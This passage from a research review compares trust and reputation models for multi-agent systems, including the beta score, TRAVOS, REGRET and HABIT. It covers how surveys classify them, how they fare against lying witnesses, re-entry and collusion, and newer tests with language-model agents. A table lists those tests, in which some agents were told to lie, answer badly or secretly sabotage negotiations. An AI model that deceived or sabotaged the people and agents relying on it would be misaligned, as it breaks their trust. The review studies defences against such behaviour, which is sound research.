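Here too, the result depends on the measure. Under the beta system, a seller using re-entry made more than twice as much profit as an honest one, because a cheat keeps the whole price as profit and an honest seller keeps only a quarter. Judged by sales, the system seems to have limited the damage, since the cheat sold only 57% as much by value as the honest seller.

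TRAVOS did worse than the beta system against every planned attack, although it had done better in most of the 2008 tests. Kerr and Cohen explain that TRAVOS is slow to give weight to witnesses' reports, which delays useful warnings when all the witnesses are honest. It also stops consulting witnesses once a buyer has enough experience of its own, so the buyer gets no warning when a seller begins to cheat others. The beta system in this test pooled every report, without the filter that had failed in 2008. Discounting witnesses' reports therefore helps when witnesses lie but makes TRAVOS perform worse when only sellers are dishonest. Neither study tested a planned attack in which both witnesses and sellers were dishonest.

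Two thirds of the sellers in Kerr and Cohen's market were dishonest. This is a harsh test, which they defend by arguing that profitable cheating will attract more cheats. But they chose the attackers' settings arbitrarily and didn't try to improve them. Their results can therefore prove that a model is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, as value imbalance did against Basic Trunits, a better version might still succeed.

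### Tests with language-model agents

Recent tests with language models use a wider range of tasks, but only some include a classical model:

| Test | Tasks | Source of errors or attacks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | Programming, logic puzzles | Agents told to answer badly | DyLAN, Reflexion |
| A-Trust | Science, mathematics, programming, general knowledge | Four attacks on agents or their messages | Ratings by GPT-4o, improbability of the text |
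| RAPS | General knowledge | Agents told to lie | Other systems for coordinating agents |
| Σ-Mem | Mathematics, reading, programming | Answers swapped between a strong and a weak model | Beta score |
| MiniRep | Mathematics, programming, labelling emotions | Seven attacks, two with an honest start | Seven methods, including majority vote and the beta score |
| CARP | Product listings | Sellers that invent features | Flat penalty, beta reputation |
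| Sarker and colleagues | Negotiation | A secret saboteur | Beta score, rubric, free judgement, random scores |

Most of these tasks have known answers, so researchers can check every agent's work, which they could not do with Epinions ratings. Some of the controls are also good. For example, Sarker and colleagues gave some of their agents random scores.

The beta score, the simplest classical trust model, is the only one in the last column. It has no defence against lying witnesses, so beating it is little evidence of how a new method would compare with TRAVOS or the personalised approach. In most of these tests that weakness hardly matters, because the bad agents give wrong answers but do not lie about how other agents performed. Cairn does test its scoring formula against slander and cliques, but only with simulated agents.

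Some of the tests are small. When no agents lied, RAPS led its best rival by only three questions out of 153, which could be chance. Its 51-point lead when three of the five agents lied is far too large for that.

The attackers are also more limited than Kerr and Cohen's. Most follow a fixed instruction, although the saboteur in the negotiations could choose its own tactics. All seven tests keep the same set of agents throughout, so a bad agent can't return under a new name or enter the market under nine names at once. Those two attacks beat every model in 2009, and they would be easy to add to a test with language models.

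## How the surveys organise the field and what they leave open

Researchers have rarely run their models on the same tests, so nobody can rank the whole field by results. Survey writers instead sort the models by how they work. They disagree about which differences matter, and sometimes about what a particular model does.

### Who produces the trust, and from what evidence

Ramchurn and colleagues divide the field into individual-level and system-level trust. At the individual level, an agent judges its partners itself, by learning from repeated dealings, collecting information about their reputations, or reasoning about their motives. At the system level, the designers choose rules under which agents do better by being honest, publish ratings so that cheats lose future business, or admit only agents with suitable certificates.

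A Vickrey auction shows why agents may need both levels. Bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the goods are worth 100 to agent A, it should bid exactly 100. A higher bid could make it pay more than 100, and a lower bid could lose it the goods when they would have sold for less than 100. The rules give bidders a reason to be honest, but only the auctioneer sees all the bids. If the second-highest bid was 80, the auctioneer can claim it was 99. A must either judge whether the auctioneer is honest or look for better rules. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a version by Hsu and Soo that picks the auctioneer at random from the bidders and encrypts the bids, so that the winner and the runner-up can check the result.

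Ramchurn and colleagues also warn against reading too much into good behaviour under strict rules. If the rules make lying impossible, an agent learns little from a partner's honesty about how that partner would act without them. A record from a tightly controlled market may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in a looser one.

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, draw a similar line between security, institutions and social control. A central institution can check whether an action was allowed, but not whether a service was good, because that depends on what the customer wanted. They then compare three earlier classifications:

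- **Sabater and Sierra (2005)** look at six features: whether the model works with numbers or with beliefs, what evidence it uses, whether a score is public or private to each truster, whether it depends on the task, how much lying the model allows for, and what kind of information the agents exchange.
- **Balke and others (2009)** follow a dealing through five stages. The agents record it, rate it, store the rating, recall it later, and adapt their behaviour.
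- **The European project eRep** looks at who computes the score. It may be the truster alone, the truster with help from witnesses, an agency that applies objective standards, or an agency that combines users' opinions.

Balke and others could not classify models by the fifth stage, because the models lacked a clear strategy for how an agent should use a score.

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir apply the first two classifications to the same 25 models, filling in those that the original surveys had left out, but the results do not match well. They treat Sabater and Sierra's "context-dependent" as equivalent to Balke's "multi-context", yet eight of the 25 models have one label without the other. Both tables grade 21 of the models by how much lying they allow for, and four get different grades. Yu and Singh's model, for example, is listed as assuming honest witnesses in one table and as allowing for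 lying in the other. Both entries could be right, since a single name in a survey may cover several versions of a model, and Yu and Singh published one that trusts every witness and another that detects deception.

None of these schemes gives much detail on how a truster finds its witnesses. *The State of the Art in Trust and Reputation Systems* (Noorian and Ulieru, 2010), however, includes this in its framework, alongside the method of calculating reputation.

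### Evaluating and deciding

Yu and colleagues separate evaluating a trustee from deciding whether to use it. They found that most research between 2002 and 2012 dealt with evaluation, which they divide into four kinds:

- **Direct evaluation** uses the truster's own past dealings.
- **Reputation-based evaluation** uses testimonies, so it also has to deal with false ones.
- **Socio-cognitive evaluation** looks at the trustee's properties, circumstances and relations with others. One model links such factors in a network and lets each truster set the strength of the links. Yu and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on these settings and are hard to verify.
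- **Organisational evaluation** relies on a trusted third party. In a framework by Kollingbaum and Norman, agents register with an authority, which supervises their contracts.

Certified reputation does not fit this division well. Yu and colleagues class it as organisational, but the references come from B's former customers, and no authority needs to supervise anyone. A truster that uses these references relies on testimony that B has selected.

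Yu and colleagues divide decision methods into greedy ones, which pick the provider with the highest score, and dynamic ones, which respond to changing conditions. With either kind, trust is worth modelling only if agents gain by cooperating. Two agents that can earn 3 and 4 alone have no reason to trust each other if they earn 7 together, but both can gain if they earn 9. In what Yu and colleagues call a convex game, an agent that joins a larger group adds at least as much as it would have added to a smaller one. An overloaded provider breaks this pattern, because each new customer makes the service slower for the others.

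Yu and colleagues list three assumptions that nearly all researchers in the field accept. Agents are self-interested, each trustee has at least one identity by which others can recognise it, and every truster prefers the most trustworthy trustee. They also list eight simplifying assumptions that only some models need. They name models that drop three of these: Jøsang and Haller's grades, TRAVOS, and a 2012 witness model by Liu and others. Work described in earlier sections supplies the other examples in this table:

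| Simplifying assumption | A model or case in which it does not hold |
|---|---|
| A dealing either succeeds or fails | Jøsang and Haller's grades |
| The truster knows the result at once | Kerr and Cohen's buyers, who discover fraud after 14 days |
| Dealings happen in separate time steps | The 2012 model by Liu and others |
| Most testimonies are reliable | TRAVOS |
| The truster's own experience is the most relevant evidence | ACT, which learns how much to rely on it |
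| A trustee's properties help to predict its behaviour | Bad providers that copy the visible features of good ones |
| The truster needs only one trustee at a time | MiniRep, which combines seven agents' answers |
| A trustee can serve any number of customers equally well | Yu and colleagues' overloaded trustees |

Dropping one assumption at a time does not show that a model can work without several at once. TRAVOS, for instance, allows for unreliable witnesses but still treats every interaction as a success or a failure.

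### Ten properties that pull against each other

Yu and colleagues also list what a good trust model should offer. The first nine properties come from work by Dingledine, Freedman and Molnar in 2000, which Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd repeated in a 2007 survey of online systems. Yu and colleagues added the tenth:

1. The score is accurate over the long term and separates newcomers from agents with a bad record.
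2. It gives more weight to current behaviour.
3. The system can update it quickly.
4. Agents cannot raise or lower it except by behaving better or worse.
5. Outliers are easy to find.
6. Nobody but the witness can learn how that witness rated someone.
7. One rating, or a few, cannot move the score much.
8. Users can understand what the score means.
9. The records show how the system calculated it.
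10. Trusters take a provider's current situation, such as its workload, into account when they choose.

No model can fully satisfy the whole list, because a score must move with new evidence to reflect current behaviour, and this makes it less smooth. Forgetting old dealings makes the beta score react faster, but it also lets a single failure move the score more.

Privacy conflicts with most defences against lying. Yu and Singh's model and TRAVOS both compare each witness's reports with what happened next, so the truster has to see individual reports. Even a system that publishes only a total can reveal an individual rating. If B's public score changes just after W1 deals with it, anyone who knows that they dealt can guess what W1 reported.

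An older list of requirements by Zacharia and Maes, reproduced by Ramchurn and colleagues, contains a similar conflict. It says that agents should be worse off if they change identity, but also that newcomers should not start with a low reputation. Zacharia and Maes's own system, SPORAS, gives newcomers a low reputation to help meet the first requirement, which violates the second. Friedman and Resnick's result on newcomers having to earn good treatment suggests that some penalty for newcomers is unavoidable where agents can freely take new names.

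### Two attempts at a common structure

*MITRA* (Staab and Muller, 2010) describes the path information takes through any trust model. Suppose B delivers a parcel a day late. A observes the delay and evaluates it as bad because the contract promised delivery on Monday. A then fuses this evaluation with others into a belief about B. Finally, A decides what to do, perhaps using B only for parcels that are not urgent.

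An agent has to filter the information it receives from other agents. A credibility filter removes reports that the agent does not believe. A subjectivity filter deals with witnesses that apply different standards. A personality filter removes evidence about how someone treats a particular partner, since a mother's devotion to her child is weak evidence of how she would treat a stranger. Most models do not distinguish reports of such partner-specific behaviour from lies.

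Staab and Muller recommend that agents combine information as late as possible, because combining it destroys detail. If W1 reports that a parcel was a day late, A can judge the delay by its own standard, but if W1 reports only that the dealing was bad, A has to accept W1's standard. A learns even less from a finished score. Combining reports late also makes it easier to notice when two of them describe the same dealing.

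Staab and Muller applied the scheme to 19 models. Only six include a separate intention to trust before acting, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that decisions got little attention. None of the 19 represents how another agent would evaluate B's behaviour, although people often consider what a friend would think of someone.

Eight years later, Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, in *Reputation assessment*, reduced the subject to two operations. Each agent turns its records into an opinion of the trustee, and the truster combines its own opinion with those of witnesses. An opinion can be a single number, a pair of counts, or something more elaborate, as long as the truster can calculate a score from it.

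The models then differ mostly in how much weight they give each past dealing. A recent dealing can count for more than an old one. To use stereotypes, A weights each dealing by how closely the provider involved resembles B, for example by dividing the number of features the two share by the number that at least one of them has. If B is insured, local and new, and the other provider is insured, local and large, they share two features out of four, so the weight is 0.5. A can also weight each dealing by its type of task in the same way and multiply the weights. But four weights of 0.5 multiply to about 0.06, and Taylor and colleagues note that A may ignore nearly all its evidence.

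They therefore also built a version that learns from the records which features matter. In a simulated market with ten types of task and honest witnesses, it gained an average of 0.83 per dealing when it used providers' features and the type of task, compared with 0.74 for the weighted version. Learning made little difference when it used only the provider's name. Most of the advantage disappeared when many witnesses were dishonest.

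### Three models in five schemes

The beta system, TRAVOS and REGRET show how far the schemes agree:

| Scheme | Beta system | TRAVOS | REGRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramchurn and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered (published later) | Individual level, reputation |
| Sabater and Sierra, extended by Pinyol and Sabater-Mir | Not covered, but the Dirichlet version has a public score built from testimonies | Not covered | Private score from own dealings, testimonies, social relations and prejudice |
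| Yu and colleagues | Direct evaluation | Reputation-based evaluation | Reputation-based evaluation, with filtering |
| Staab and Muller | A central service forms a collective view | The truster forms its own view | The truster forms its own view, a collective view and an intention |
| Taylor and colleagues | Own and witness evidence | Own evidence and discounted witness evidence | Own and witness evidence |

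TRAVOS is the easiest model to classify, because every scheme that covers it describes the truster as forming its own judgement with the help of witnesses. However, Staab and Muller's table of evaluation, fusion and decisions gives it the same marks as Sen and Sajja's majority vote. The table leaves out filters, so it doesn't show the main thing TRAVOS does, which is to discount witnesses.

The beta system appears in a different place each time because it is mainly a formula. It gives a direct evaluation when a truster enters only its own dealings, and a reputation when a website enters everybody's ratings. Taylor and colleagues' general formula also gets the beta system wrong by averaging the counts from all the sources instead of adding them. Suppose A has two good dealings with B and asks one witness that has never met B. Averaging A's two good dealings with the witness's zero gives one,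 so B's score falls from 0.75 to 0.67 although A has learned nothing new about B.

The classification schemes differ most on whether REGRET can handle lying. Ramchurn and colleagues write that it does not deal with strategic lies. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir place it at the highest of three levels for allowing for lies, and Yu and colleagues list it among the models that filter testimony, but Taylor and colleagues group it with models that use witnesses without discounting them. This may again be because they read different versions. Taylor and colleagues cite papers from 2001, while Staab and Muller cite Sabater's later thesis, which contains the rules for doubting a rival or a friend of the trustee.

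### Hostile majorities and collusion

Yu and colleagues point out that filters relying on the truster's own experience are circular. A truster asks witnesses because it has too little experience, but it needs experience to judge their reports. A filter that compares the reports with one another avoids this problem, but fails when most of the reports are false.

Taylor and colleagues' tests show how much depends on the kind of lie. Twenty trusters chose among 100 providers for 250 rounds and asked ten witnesses about each candidate. The table gives the average gain per dealing with one type of task; choosing at random earned about 0.5:

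| Method | All witnesses honest | Half reverse their ratings | Half report at random | Half slander some providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience only | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Pooling every report | 1.28 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| Discounting, as in TRAVOS | 1.29 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Reinterpreting, as in HABIT | 1.04 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.07 |

HABIT learns how each witness's ratings relate to the truster's own, so it can use even a witness that always reports the opposite of the truth. It helped greatly against reversed ratings, but reduced the truster's gains by about a fifth when everyone was honest. Slander had little effect on any method. The best method therefore depends on how the witnesses lie, which a truster does not know in advance.

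In a harder test with ten types of task, only about a quarter of the witnesses seem to have been honest. Consulting them still helped slightly. A truster with no information beyond ratings gained 0.46 from its own experience alone and 0.51 when it also used discounted testimony.

Wang, Muller and Sun proved that some patterns of lies defeat any filter. Trusters that can check witnesses against their own dealings now have workable defences, but a newcomer surrounded by liars has none unless it can get evidence from outside the group.

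Ramchurn and colleagues found in 2004 that very few models could prevent or deal with collusion. ACT, TAUCA and later models each limit some forms of it, but colluders can adapt. Yu and colleagues describe sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, who built up reputations through fake sales. Buyers learned to spot them by how fast their scores rose, so the sellers began raising their scores more slowly. TAUCA also fails to detect a small enough rise. Yu and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to study how real reputations grow over time.

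Public blockchains now provide such records, and they suggest that collusion is far from solved. Xiong and colleagues flagged most of the raters in the ERC-8004 registries as coordinated. The registries take plain averages of ratings, without any of the defences researchers had published over the previous twenty years.

### Tests, busy providers and people

Researchers still mostly test models in their own simulations, as the surveys complain, but there has been some progress. Taylor and colleagues reused a market designed by Burnett and others, and published their code. Studies of two other models used the same market, which makes the results easier to compare. However, the providers in this market do not plan attacks, so it could not replace Kerr and Cohen's tests. Tests with language models have real answers to check, and blockchain records have real attackers, but no test yet combines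 real attackers with reliable knowledge of who lied.

Limited capacity is the problem on which Yu and colleagues spend most effort. They consider it reasonable to assume that a file server or an online video can serve everyone, but not a human worker. In their model, the cost of sending work to a provider is

cost = load × delay / reputation

A provider with a reputation of 0.9, 30 waiting jobs and a delay of three time steps has a cost of 100. One with a reputation of 0.6, ten jobs and a delay of one has a cost of about 17, so it would be the better choice despite its lower reputation.

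They also suggest including lateness in the beta score. A late job can count as a complete failure, which is the rule they used in their simulation of overloaded trustees. Alternatively, a successful job can earn partial credit:

credit = 1 − time taken / time allowed

The rest of the job then counts as bad. This version penalises punctual providers. A provider that always does perfect work in half the time allowed would end up with a score near 0.5, the same as one that finishes instantly but fails half the time.

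Yu and colleagues want each provider to get work in proportion to its reputation over the long run, which they call social equity. SWORD and DRAFT were early attempts that did not resolve the problem. The recent tests with language models do not resolve it either, because the errors in those tests come from attacks, bad instructions or weak models rather than overload.

Human participants raise further questions. People can judge the accuracy of a transcript more easily than software can, but software is better at tracking hundreds of deadlines. Yu and colleagues therefore propose that people rate the quality of work and software adjust the rating for lateness. They also argue that more work does not always benefit a person, so a system that sends its best workers ever more jobs may harm them. They call for models that leave room for a life outside work. Yu's tests of SWORD used simulated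 crowdsourcing markets, so they cannot show how real workers would fare. Nunes and colleagues studied people as users who read explanations of scores, not as the providers being scored.

Ramchurn and colleagues raised two more problems. One is that models penalise a provider for failures outside its control, such as a delivery delayed by a storm. Taylor and colleagues tested a remedy that gives such dealings a tenth of the normal weight. When outside events affected a quarter of dealings, trusters that pooled testimonies gained 0.70 per dealing with the remedy and 0.62 without it. Trusters that used only their own experience did slightly worse with the remedy, perhaps because they had too few dealings to discount any. The remedy also requires the truster to know the cause of a failure, and a careless provider has an incentive to blame outside events.

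The other problem is that two agents may expect different things from "good service" and have no way to tell each other. HABIT and POSSTR learn to translate between agents, but they need enough shared experience. The ERC-8004 registries still have a very basic form of this problem, with raters using different scales under the same label.

### What proposals for web agents take from this work

Ramchurn and colleagues expected the web to provide the first large-scale use of agents in everyday life. They adapted a story in which a woman's software agent looks for a physiotherapist for her mother, checks which ones the insurance covers, consults trusted rating services and negotiates appointments with the clinics' agents. At each step they noted what kind of trust the agent would need. For example, it would need authentication before it could handle medical data, and a rating service that rewards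 patients for reporting.

Current proposals divide the work in much the same way. The Agent Name Service and ERC-8004 keep identity separate from reputation. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish public reputation from private thresholds, much as Yu and colleagues separate evaluation from decision. Cairn reuses the beta score with forgetting, and AgentReputation's cards keep scores specific to a task, in line with older advice.

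These proposals use much less of the research on judging witnesses, and neither Cairn nor ERC-8004 weighs raters by their past accuracy. One possible reason is that the older models require all the trust data to be on one platform, a point made in the paper on telecom vendors. A truster can compare a witness's past reports with later results only if it can find those reports, match them to the same witness and read them on a common scale.
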